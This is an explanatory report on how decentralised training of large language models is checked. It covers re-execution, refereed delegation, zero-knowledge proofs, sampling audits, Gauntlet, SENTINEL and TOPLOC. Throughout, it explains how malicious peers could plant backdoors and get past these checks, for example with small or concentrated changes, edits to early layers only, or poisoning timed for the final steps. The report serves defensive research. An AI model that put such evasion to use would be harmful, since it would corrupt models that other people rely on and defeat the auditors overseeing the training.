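The overhead fell sharply between the first two rows, partly because larger matrices keep the GPU busier and partly because Arun and colleagues had not optimised some of DistilBERT's operations. It doesn't keep falling, though. When the models were run without training, the overhead was 98% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 58% for the 1-billion-parameter model on the smaller A100.

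RepOps has two limits that matter more for large models. First, it works only with 32-bit numbers, which take twice the memory of the commonly used 16-bit numbers. The researchers' GPUs did not have enough memory to train all 8 billion parameters in that format. Second, it guarantees identical results only when each run uses a single GPU. A Covenant peer combines partial results from at least eight GPUs, which adds another place where the order of operations can vary. Arun and colleagues left runs on multiple GPUs for future work.

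Arun and colleagues describe another method, which Megha Srivastava and colleagues tried in 2024. The computer calculates in higher precision and then rounds, and the trainer records the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. A checker who follows the record should get identical numbers. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the record was 18 megabytes per step, or 3.6 terabytes over 200,000 steps.

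### Does a larger model leave more room for error?

The alternative is to accept a peer's result if it lies close enough to the checker's:

distance between the two sets of parameters < ε

The tolerance ε has to be large enough for honest peers to pass. If each of *d* parameters carries an independent rounding error of typical size *s*, two honest results differ by about s√d. So ε grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as did the deviation an attacker could hide under distance-based aggregation. It would be about 7 times larger for Covenant-72B than for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An attacker could concentrate all of the allowed error in a few parameters.

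However, the length of an honest update also grows as √d if each parameter moves by the same typical amount, so the tolerance stays the same as a fraction of the update. The tolerance can also be much smaller than under robust aggregation, where honest updates differ more because peers train on different text. Here the checker repeats the calculation on the same text, so honest results differ only by rounding.

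Rounding errors could grow with depth, because each layer starts from the errors of the layer before it. Covenant-72B has 80 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16. Errors can also build up from one training step to the next, since the second step starts from two slightly different models. These are reasons to expect larger models to need a looser tolerance, but measuring the effect would require comparing honest repeats of the same steps at several model sizes and on several kinds of GPU.

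### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to check a finished training run without repeating all of it. The trainer keeps a log of the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the model. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one and compares the results within a tolerance. To save work, it repeats only the segments in which the parameters changed most. This assumes that honest training moves the model in small steps, so a forged log should contain suspicious jumps.

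A cheat can therefore avoid the check by keeping its changes small. Backdoors suit this kind of evasion because they need only small changes to the parameters. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) describes attacks on proof-of-learning.

The log also grows with the model. Wojdyla calculates that a Covenant-72B checkpoint with the high-precision parameters and the optimiser's records would take about 870 gigabytes, so 20 of them would take about 17 terabytes. A related 2023 method from Dami Choi and colleagues tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the text it was just trained on. It can detect a trainer's use of unauthorised text but not backdoors.

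### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Refereed delegation gives a much stronger guarantee without a powerful checker. Several providers run the same program, and as long as one of them is honest, the client ends up with the correct result. Verde, the system that Arun and colleagues built, applies this idea to neural networks. If two trainers return different models, they settle the dispute as follows:

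1. Each trainer sends a referee the hashes of its saved checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differ, so the dispute must lie between that checkpoint and the one before.
2. The trainers repeat only that stretch, saving checkpoints more often, until they find the first training step on which they disagree. With 100 checkpoints at each level, three levels are enough to find one step among 200,000.
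3. Each trainer breaks the disputed step into operations, such as a single matrix multiplication, and sends a hash for each one. The hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
4. If the trainers disagree about what the operation was or what went into it, the referee can settle the matter from the model's description and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that one operation itself.

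With *N* checkpoints at each level, the trainers repeat 1/(N − 1) of the run during a dispute, or about 5% with 20 checkpoints and 1% with 100. The referee does about a hundredth of the work of running the model, and it can split a large matrix multiplication into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes. Its burden therefore grows far more slowly than the model.

The trainers' workload does not shrink. At least two trainers must each do all the training, and with RepOps each takes 67% longer at 1 billion parameters on an A100, so two trainers use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as ordinary training. If 20 data-parallel peers trained in pairs on the same text to check each other, the network would get only 10 distinct updates per round.

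Hashing also takes longer as models grow. On one Apple computer, hashing the parameters and optimiser records took 2.5 seconds for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and about 15 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version. At that rate, Covenant-72B would need more than two minutes. Its peers had 20 minutes for 30 steps, or 40 seconds per step, so they could not hash every step on such a computer. This is why Verde saves only some checkpoints and fills in the rest if a dispute arises.

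If every trainer is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result. Arun and colleagues want many trainers who are unlikely to collude or share a data centre, and such trainers are harder to find for a larger model. They also suggest that a program on a blockchain could act as referee, but the Ethereum Virtual Machine, the standard environment for such programs, has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

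### Checking only the last layers

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, proposed Proof-of-Training-Steps, which repeats only part of each training step. The auditor takes the model as it was before the step, freezes the early layers, trains only the last ones on the text the trainer claims to have used, and compares the result with the trainer's last layers. If the trainer secretly used poisoned text, the two should differ by more than a set tolerance, which the auditor bases on the differences between repeated honest runs.

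Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on batches of 16,384 tokens. In three of them, checking only the final layer, which converts activations into next-token scores, revealed an attack when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same check revealed the attack only at 50%, although 10% was enough to make the model refuse 56% of legitimate requests containing the trigger. Checking up to five more layers closed most of this detection gap.

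Verification was up to three times faster than training, and the arithmetic of training suggests that a larger model wouldn't improve on this. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, about two of which belong to the forward pass, which turns text into predictions. The auditor still has to run the whole forward pass, because freezing layers saves work only in the backward pass, which computes gradients. Checking therefore takes at least a third as much computation as training at any size.

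The memory saving is larger, because frozen layers need 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. Covenant-72B's final layer would have about 2.1 billion parameters, so an auditor checking only that layer would need about 176 gigabytes before activations. On paper, this fits on a single B200, while a Covenant peer needed at least eight B200s.

But the method would not fit Covenant's training procedure. Detection got worse when Seddik and colleagues checked two to four steps at once, because errors built up while the early layers stayed frozen. A Covenant peer reports only after 30 steps, so the auditor would need a copy of the model after each step. The method also requires the peer and the auditor to use identical hardware, and it works poorly for adapters, which leave the final layer unchanged.

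The tests also left out an obvious attacker, one who trains the final layers honestly and alters only the earlier ones. Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor of this kind from the second stage of a pipeline, without touching the last layers. An auditor who compares only the last layers after a single step might see nothing unusual.

### Proofs that don't repeat the training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The checker neither repeats the work nor needs to hold the model. For a training step, the prover does roughly the following:

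1. It commits to the parameters and the text by publishing short fingerprints, so it can't change them later.
2. It rewrites the step in whole-number arithmetic, because proofs don't work directly on floating-point numbers.
3. It proves each matrix multiplication as a claim about a very long sum. The checker sends random challenges, and each challenge halves the number of remaining terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A prover with a wrong total would almost certainly fail.
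4. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, it proves that every input and output appears together in a public table.

Proofs of complete training steps, in which every parameter changes, have so far covered only small models. The largest of these in the comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a 10-million-parameter image classifier, for which a 2024 system called Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each step. Covenant-72B has about 7,000 times as many parameters.

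Adapters make it feasible to prove training for larger models because most of the parameters stay fixed. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report the newest measurements in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, where they timed the same system on an 80-gigabyte A100. Taotao Wang worked on both papers, so the newer measurements aren't an independent check.

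| Tokens in the step | Proving time, 7 billion | Proving time, 13 billion | GPU memory, 7 billion | GPU memory, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 s | 45 s | 14 GB | 21 GB |
| 512 | 76 s | 95 s | 19 GB | 27 GB |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 327 s | 40 GB | 56 GB |

Proving took 18% to 29% longer for a model almost twice as large, so proving time grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The length of the text affected proving time more than the size of the model did. One reason is that proving facts about the fixed parameters takes about 12 seconds at either size, while the work on activations and other intermediate values grows with the text.

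Xia and colleagues calculate that the longest proof for the 7-billion-parameter model takes 11,100 times as long as the training step. That would mean a step of 23 milliseconds, which looks too short. An A100 at peak speed would need about four times that long just for the forward pass on 2,048 tokens, which takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations. An earlier figure for this system, about a thousand times, is more plausible.

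Even a thousandfold slowdown rules out proving a large pretraining run. In each round, a Covenant peer processed 5,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 327 seconds per sequence, the proving time for the 13-billion-parameter model, an A100 would take about 22 days to prove one round, compared with the 20 minutes allowed for the round itself. A proof for Covenant-72B would take longer because the model is larger and all its parameters change. The proofs also cover an integer version of the calculation, so a network would have to train in that format or accept that the proven calculation differs from the one it ran.

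Checking these proofs can also be slow. Checking the longest step of the 13-billion-parameter model took 47 seconds, far longer than a checker with a suitable GPU would need to repeat the step. The proof is useful when the checker lacks such hardware or isn't allowed to see the data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report proofs that take 17 to 31 seconds per adapter step, which they combine into one certificate for the whole run that takes under 200 milliseconds to check. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so the result is weak evidence about scaling.

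Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove the finished model's loss instead of the training run. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. The work of proving this doesn't depend on the number of training steps. From 125 million to 13 billion parameters, a 104-fold increase, the estimated proving time for 512 tokens rose only 8.3-fold, to 131 seconds. Committing to the parameters took about two minutes per billion, which would be about two and a half hours for Covenant-72B. Liang and colleagues added up these times from tests of separate operations and didn't run a complete proof.

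This kind of proof scales well, but even a valid one can't rule out a backdoor, because backdoored models score almost the same as clean ones on ordinary text.

### How many rounds must an auditor check?

Since checking everything is expensive, an auditor can check a random sample. Suppose a run has *R* rounds, *c* of which are corrupt, and the auditor picks a round at random *n* times. If a check always exposes a corrupt round, the chance of catching at least one is

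1 − (1 − c/R)ⁿ

If 5 rounds are corrupt and an auditor makes 100 random checks, the chance of checking at least one corrupt round is about 39% when there are 1,000 rounds and 5% when there are 10,000. (If the auditor never picks the same round twice, the first figure is 41%.) With 10,000 rounds, the auditor would need 1,000 checks to get back to 39%.

Whether larger models are harder to audit therefore depends on how many rounds an attacker has to corrupt. If the attack takes 0.5% of the rounds, the attacker has to corrupt 50 out of 10,000, and 100 checks again have a 39% chance of catching one. If five rounds are enough in a run of any length, the auditor has to check a constant share of the rounds to keep the same chance of catching one, so the number of checks grows with the length of the run.

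Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tested. Applying this to audits is an inference, because they counted documents scattered through ordinary training, and no one has shown that a fixed number of corrupt rounds in a decentralised network is enough. A Covenant peer could fit all 250 documents into one round, but a short burst of poison tends to fade. If a fixed number of corrupt rounds is enough, larger models favour the attacker, provided that their extra training text means more rounds rather than bigger ones.

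Auditors are less likely to detect corruption when they check individual submissions. Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens correspond to about 5,500 rounds and 93,000 submissions. If five submissions were corrupt, 100 random checks would have a 0.5% chance of finding at least one. Checking a tenth of the submissions would raise the chance to about 41%, but would take a tenth of the computation of the whole run.

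An auditor can sample only the work that peers have recorded. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system in which the trainer commits to the numbers passing between blocks of the model, and trusted hardware later reruns randomly chosen blocks. The system increased training time by 11% to 36% across the models tested. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the records took up 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples.

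### Can honest training repair what the audits miss?

An auditor doesn't have to catch every corrupt step if later honest training removes the damage. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, built a defence on this effect, which they call backdoor absorption. They simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, training ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The model's owner picked one trainer at random for each step. A malicious trainer added a small patch of pixels to 30% of its images so that the model would misclassify images with that patch.

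With absorption alone, the backdoor worked on 99.5% of marked images after 10,000 steps, about the same as when a single malicious trainer did all the work. When the owner also audited 10% of the steps at random and cut a trainer's weight in the random draw by 20% each time it caught that trainer, the success rate fell to 7.2%. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 80%, and the audits added less than 3% to the computing time.

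Most of the gain must have come from the penalties, which made known offenders less likely to be chosen. Seddik and colleagues assumed that an audit detects a malicious step 90% of the time, so auditing a tenth of the steps directly blocks only 9% of the malicious ones.

Their mathematical model shows why absorption needs this help. They estimated that two malicious steps could plant the backdoor, while 28 honest steps in a row would push its success rate below 50%. If a share *q* of the steps is honest, the expected wait for *m* honest steps in a row is

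(1 − qᵐ) / ((1 − q) · qᵐ)

With *m* = 28, that comes to about 540 million steps if half the steps are honest and 64 steps if 95% are. Even in the second case, the attacker can plant the backdoor again. By the paper's formulas, it would be active between 14% and 76% of the time, depending on whether an honest step removes a half-planted backdoor or only delays it.

The defence also depends on conditions that an open network may not meet:

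- The attacker must not know when training will end, or it could wait and poison the last few steps. A project that announces how many tokens it will train on gives this away.
- A caught trainer must not be able to return under a new name with its full weight restored. Covenant's blockchain identities didn't prevent that.
- One trainer must work at a time, so that purely honest steps exist. Covenant-72B's network averaged several peers' submissions in each round, so a single attacker accepted every time would leave no purely honest rounds, though averaging would dilute its updates.

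The 90% detection rate comes from the group's own Proof-of-Training-Steps, which it tested on language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The absorption was tested only on the image classifier, which is more than 6,000 times smaller than Covenant-72B. Language models may recover much more slowly. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter models survived all the clean post-training, and smaller models lost it more often. If that pattern holds at larger sizes, auditors will have to check a larger share of the steps, but a smaller share could be enough if larger models forget more, as they did in Graf and colleagues' tests.

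## What do live networks check, and what gets past them?

Repeating or proving every training step takes too much computation for a large run, so live networks use lighter tests. They check whether an update lowers the loss, whether activations look normal, or whether an answer came from the right model. These tests catch peers that skip work, faulty machines and crude sabotage. A backdoor can get past them because it barely changes what they measure. Some of the tests also become weaker as models grow, mainly because there are fewer peers to compare.

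### How Covenant-72B scored its peers

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its first use, an open run on Bittensor that trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Gauntlet measures how much a peer's update improves the shared model, without checking whether the peer followed instructions, and the network pays the peer accordingly.

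1. The validator picks a few peers at random. For each one, it calculates the shared model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying the peer's update Δ, scaled down by a factor β:

   LossScore = loss(θ) − loss(θ − βΔ)

The validator measures how much a peer's update helps the model on random text, and a helpful update gets a positive score. It then repeats the measurement on text that the network assigned to that peer. An honest update should help more on the assigned text than on random text, but an update copied from another peer would not have this advantage. Because loss scores vary a lot between rounds, the validator ranks the tested peers against one another and updates a running rating for each. It also runs fast checks on many more peers. An upload must arrive on time and in the right format, and a few parameters from the peer's copy of the model must match the validator's.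 Each failure cuts the peer's running score for assigned text by a quarter. The validator then multiplies the rating by the assigned-text score. The best peers' updates enter the average with equal weight, and the network ignores the rest.

A peer's score takes time to fall, so Covenant-72B's network also rescaled each update relative to the median length. This limits one peer's influence but does not make it negligible. If 17 updates of equal length all point the same way, an attacker who sent one of them contributes 6% of the combined step. If they point in unrelated directions, the honest updates partly cancel out, and the attacker's update is 1/√17, or 24%, of the step's length.

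As another safeguard, the 1.2-billion-parameter run kept only the sign of each parameter's change after averaging, so every parameter moved by the same amount. The update rule that Lidin and colleagues give for Covenant-72B has no such step, so a peer could concentrate the length allowed for its update in a few parameters. As with distance-based rules, a larger model may give it more room to do so.

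### What the loss score leaves out

Measuring loss takes only forward passes, so the validator could run Covenant-72B on far less hardware than a peer needed. The validator still needs memory in proportion to the model's size, but this test remains practical at sizes where re-execution is not.

The validator can't test every peer in every round. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, it measured the loss for 5 peers per round, while the average included 15 updates, so at least 10 of those updates entered the model without a loss test in that round.

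Lidin and colleagues simulated the rating with three peers. It distinguished the baseline peer from one that trained on twice as much text and from another that had fallen three steps behind. They didn't simulate a poisoned update, whose rating would probably differ much less from the baseline's. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take up only a small part of a Covenant peer's text for one round. If the peer trained honestly on the rest, its update should still lower the loss on both random and assigned text.

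This holds at any model size, and Lidin and colleagues themselves list malicious peers that the system fails to detect as a remaining risk.

Gauntlet also gives peers freedom that makes the training hard to reconstruct. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss fell faster than in a controlled run with the same number of peers. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants processed extra data or tuned their settings, which the payments encourage. They can only estimate how much data the model trained on, at 100 to 200 billion tokens. An auditor searching for poisoned training text would not know everything the model was trained on.

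### Who checks the validator?

Bittensor lets several validators score the same peers and combines their scores by a consensus rule. Each validator deposits tokens, called a stake, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of peers to include and the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise both.

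Until then, the peers have to trust that this validator tests fairly and doesn't fill the list with its own machines. A large stake gives the validator something to lose, but doesn't prove that it is competent or independent. The peers also depend on a cloud storage company, since every update passes through its servers.

### Watching the messages in a pipeline

Gauntlet compares complete updates, but no single peer in a pipeline produces one. An error in an early stage also spreads to every later stage, so honest peers can appear to be at fault. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, 2026) proposes a check for this setting.

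SENTINEL puts trusted computers called verifiers between the stages, and every message passes through one. Verifiers don't repeat any training, so they can run on ordinary processors. Several workers hold a copy of each stage and process different text. The verifier keeps a running average of their activations:

average now = 0.9 × previous average + 0.1 × mean of the workers' latest activations

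It does the same for the gradients travelling back, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then judges each worker as follows:

- It measures how far the worker's message lies from the running average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. Exceeding the threshold on any of them counts as a violation.
- The thresholds adapt to recent honest messages. The verifier finds the range that covers the middle half of their deviations, and flags a message whose deviation is more than a certain multiple of that range from the median. It adjusts the multiple to keep false alarms below a target, such as 1%.
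- When it flags a worker, it tells the later verifiers to blame any oddities in that batch on the earlier fault. On the way back, it sends the stored average gradient so that training can continue.
- It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a deviation is 100 times the threshold. A worker clears one violation by completing 100 clean steps in a row.

When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages with the current average instead of the running average, only 23% of the workers they flagged were malicious, and training went badly wrong.

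### Does SENTINEL work as well on larger models?

Most tests used a model with 600 million parameters spread over 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages. In the harder tests, three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. The table shows precision (the share of flagged workers that were malicious), recall (the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL flagged) and F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column compares the attacked model's perplexity with that of a model trained without attackers.

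| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion (Llama 4 design) | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | −1.1% |
| 0.6 billion (Llama 3 design) | 81.8% | 92.3% | 86.7% | −1.3% |
| 1 billion (DeepSeek-V3 design) | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | +2.8% |
| 4 billion (Llama 3 design) | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | +4.7% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues claim that SENTINEL's F1 scores are consistently above 90%. That holds for most tests of a single attack on the smallest models, but SENTINEL missed nearly a third of the attackers when 176 workers trained a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's size could explain the drop, but this run also used a small batch to save computation, and the researchers had chosen the settings on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. In separate tests, some workers added random noise to their activations. SENTINEL caught none of them in a 1.2-billion-parameter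 model, and only 26% when 256 workers trained the 0.6-billion-parameter one.

Wider layers may also weaken the check. One of its measures averages the differences over all the numbers in an activation. The 0.6-billion-parameter model has 1,024 numbers per token and Covenant-72B has 8,192, so a change to one number would count for an eighth as much. Honest variation in the average might shrink too, by a factor of up to √8. An attacker could then change one number by roughly 3 to 8 times as much before this measure caught it. This estimate comes only from the formula, and the other measures may catch some of these changes.

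### Do the attacks that slip through do little harm?

Dolatabadi and colleagues accept that SENTINEL misses weak attacks, but argue that these barely affect training. They prove that if a worker keeps its messages within the threshold, training still converges to the neighbourhood of a good solution, and the size of that neighbourhood is proportional to the threshold. In their tests of more than 75 attack set-ups, SENTINEL caught the most harmful attacks more often than less harmful ones.

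The evidence supports this for sabotage that aims to ruin the model, though the remaining harm isn't negligible. SENTINEL detected none of the workers who reversed their gradients or flipped the signs of some of the numbers in them. In those tests the loss ended between 3.89 and 3.99, compared with 3.82 without an attack, so perplexity was 8% to 19% higher. Some of the attacks that SENTINEL stopped would have pushed the loss above 10.

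The argument doesn't extend to backdoors. The proof and the experiments both measure harm by the loss, and Ersoy and colleagues inserted a backdoor from a middle stage that barely changed it. On text without the trigger, the altered layers would probably produce activations close to honest ones. Nobody seems to have tested SENTINEL against this attack, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats their method doesn't address.

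### An honest majority at every stage

SENTINEL assumes that the verifiers and the workers holding the first and last layers are honest. It also needs a warm-up with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in most tests. An operator like Pluralis could meet these conditions, but would find it harder to guarantee the remaining assumption, that fewer than half the workers at each stage are malicious.

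Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many malicious workers a network can tolerate if it assigns workers to stages at random. With *p* stages, *d* workers per stage and an accepted failure probability ε, the safe share of malicious workers is

1/2 − √(ln(p/ε) / 2d)

For a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Workers | Stages | Workers per stage | Safe share of malicious workers |
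|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 8 | No guarantee |
| 256 | 16 | 16 | 2% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 100 | 31% |
| 1,600 | 50 | 32 | 13.5% |

In the last two rows, the same 1,600 workers train a model split into 16 stages and one split into 50. The larger model has fewer workers at each stage, so attackers are more likely to outnumber honest workers at a stage by chance. Adding workers in proportion to the number of stages would remove most of this effect.

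The formula is cautious, so a network could be safe above these limits. But the risk is real in the 128-worker grid that Dolatabadi and colleagues used for most of their experiments. If a quarter of the workers were malicious and the network placed them at random, there would be an over 80% chance that at least one stage lacked an honest majority. They avoided this in their main tests by assigning exactly two attackers to each group of eight.

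They also ran SENTINEL on 128 rented cloud machines in different places, using SWARM, a pipeline system designed for unreliable computers. Training survived a mixture of attacks. That test was closer to a live network, but the researchers controlled all the machines and kept attackers out of the first and last two stages.

### Checking answers in INTELLECT-2

Reinforcement learning allows a different solution, because strangers can generate answers without updating the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Strangers generated the answers and a trusted cluster did all the training, so no stranger could send a corrupted gradient. The strangers still did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trusted cluster.

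A dishonest worker could save money by answering with a smaller model. To prevent this, the network used a method called TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed as follows:

1. While the model writes, the worker reads the activations of its last layer. Every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest numbers and their positions and encodes them in a proof of 258 bytes.
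2. A trusted validator runs the correct model on the finished answer. All the tokens already exist, so it can process them in one pass, up to 100 times faster than the worker wrote them.
3. The validator compares its own largest numbers with the proof and tolerates small differences.

The largest numbers are useful because rounding affects them less. Ong and colleagues compared two honest calculations for the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, was the same for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

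Model size doesn't seem to weaken this check much. The proof stays at 258 bytes however wide the model is, and checking an answer remains much faster than writing it. But the validator has to hold the whole model, which was 62 gigabytes for INTELLECT-2. Answer length may matter more, because rounding errors build up as an answer gets longer. INTELLECT-2 allowed sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, far beyond the 2,048th token.

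TOPLOC shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked how probable the chosen tokens were under the right model, since text from a smaller model contains more tokens that are improbable under the larger one. They also checked that workers hadn't cut answers short, and made each worker take questions from a fixed random sequence so that it couldn't choose easy ones.

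Subtle edits could still get through, because a few altered words in an answer of thousands of tokens would hardly change the overall distribution of probabilities. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, false arithmetic got past a stricter test that examined every token. The workers also ran the program that scored their answers, and those scores only had to fall within set limits to pass the check.

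Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which another peer could regenerate an answer exactly. The network would have to publish the random seed for each answer, and all computers would have to produce identical results, which requires software like RepOps that slows computation. Every peer would also have to hold the same model. In decentralised systems that let peers train different models, a checker would need a copy of each.

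### A backdoor test at 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a defence against backdoors on Qwen2.5 72B, a model about the size of Covenant-72B. They fine-tuned Qwen with adapters for eight simulated government agencies, each with its own data, such as legal questions or company reports. One malicious agency tried to plant a backdoor over 200 rounds.

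With three standard ways of combining updates, the backdoor's success rate reached about 90% within 40 rounds. Under FLock, it stayed near zero. The 90% result is evidence that a 72-billion-parameter model doesn't resist backdoors simply by being large. The experiment had no smaller model for comparison, so it can't show whether size makes the attack easier.

In FLock, trainers and validators both deposit a stake. Each validator *j*, with stake *s*ⱼ, gives a submitted model a score *r*ⱼ, and the system combines the scores:

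final score = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

A validator with most of the stake therefore largely decides the result. Validators also earn more when their scores are closer to the final one. This discourages careless scoring, but a validator that noticed a backdoor the others missed could lose income for reporting it.

Cheng and colleagues credit the validators with rejecting the malicious updates, but don't explain how the validators recognised them. The attacker had designed the backdoor to leave general test scores intact, so those scores alone should not have revealed it. The validators may have used a test that requires knowing the backdoor's trigger, which validators in a real network wouldn't know. All eight agencies also ran on one 64-GPU cluster, so the experiment didn't test a network of strangers.

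The paper's headline figure, a 68% reduction in attack success, refers instead to how often specially written prompts made the finished model give harmful answers. That rate fell from 38.3% for the original model to 12.1% for the best results under FLock.

### Can payments and penalties prevent cheating?

Networks hope that peers will behave honestly because cheating costs them money. Suppose a cheat gains *g* each time, the network catches it with probability *p*, and a caught cheat loses *L*. Cheating doesn't pay if

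p × L > g

If a worker saves $10 by using a smaller model and the network checks one answer in ten, cheating is unprofitable only if the worker loses more than $100 when caught. Larger models cost more to run, so skipping work saves more, and the penalty or the share of work checked would have to rise. INTELLECT-2 expelled any worker whose file failed the checks and took part of their stake.

This logic works poorly against backdoors. If no check tests for them, *p* is close to zero, so even a huge penalty has little effect. The attacker's gain may also come from outside the network, for instance from someone who wants to compromise the finished model's users, so it could far exceed any stake.

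Payment rules can also change who takes part. Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each peer's score and squares the result before dividing the money. A peer that scores 2 above the lowest therefore earns as much as four peers that each score 1 above it, so someone with ten GPUs earns more by running one strong peer than ten weak ones. This discourages people from registering many identities to earn more, but it also favours a few large peers. The network then has fewer independent updates to compare, which is already a problem for larger models.

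Rewards don't always follow the quality of the work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) reports that the network's existing rewards are based on stake and proposes tying part of each reward to measured performance. In a test on past data, one such rule changed the correlations between validators' rewards and their stake or performance by only about 0.003. The analysis covers many Bittensor projects, so it doesn't show how Covenant's validators earned their rewards.

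### Signs of cheating in real runs

Published accounts of Bittensor's training runs contain a few signs of cheating. Lidin and colleagues report that Gauntlet filtered out submissions to Covenant-72B that looked low-quality or dishonest, such as suspected copies. Copying is tempting because every peer can read the others' uploads. Lidin and colleagues also found that rescaling updates in the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run reduced the effect of Byzantine peers, which suggests that some peers sent bad updates, though perhaps by mistake.

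Neither account gives the number of cheats, but the Covenant-72B figures put an upper bound on how many submissions the checks could have removed. The network received an average of 24.4 updates per round and left out 7.5. The cap of 20 contributors per round accounts for at least 4.4 of those. At most 3.1 per round, or about 17,000 over the whole run, could have failed for other reasons, including poor quality, technical faults and copying. The loss score would probably have missed a planted backdoor, so the absence of a reported one is weak evidence that the model has none.

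## Can privacy protection keep up with model size without blinding the checks?

Every check in live networks relies on access to an update, an activation or an answer, and privacy protection blurs or hides those same messages. A network can add noise so that no single training example stands out, use cryptography so that nobody sees an individual peer's update, or process everything inside hardware that its owner can't look into. These methods scale differently with model size.

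### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the result. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record and any set of outcomes *O*:

P(training on *D* gives a result in *O*) ≤ e^ε · P(training on *D′* gives a result in *O*) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, including one record in the data can make any outcome, even the model reproducing that record, at most e^ε ≈ 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

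McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the usual way to train under this limit. Each step goes like this:

1. Pick a random batch of about *B* examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit *C*, shrink it to length *C* and keep its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
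4. Add a random number to every coordinate of the sum, which has one coordinate per parameter. The random numbers have a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by *B* and pass the result to the optimiser.

If *C* is 1 and three gradients have lengths 0.5, 2 and 4, the computer leaves the first unchanged, halves the second and quarters the third. No example can then change the sum by more than *C*, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

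Random numbers in *d* coordinates have a combined length that grows with √d, so after step 5:

length of the noise ≈ σC√d / B

The average of the clipped gradients cannot be longer than *C*, however many parameters the model has. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, with a σ of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 examples (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), so the noise was about 4% as long as *C*. With the same settings and 72.7 billion parameters, the noise would be 8.5 times longer, or 32% of *C*. The average gradient would be much shorter than *C*, because gradients from different examples partly cancel. Bringing the noise back to 4% of *C* would require batches of about 4.4 million examples.

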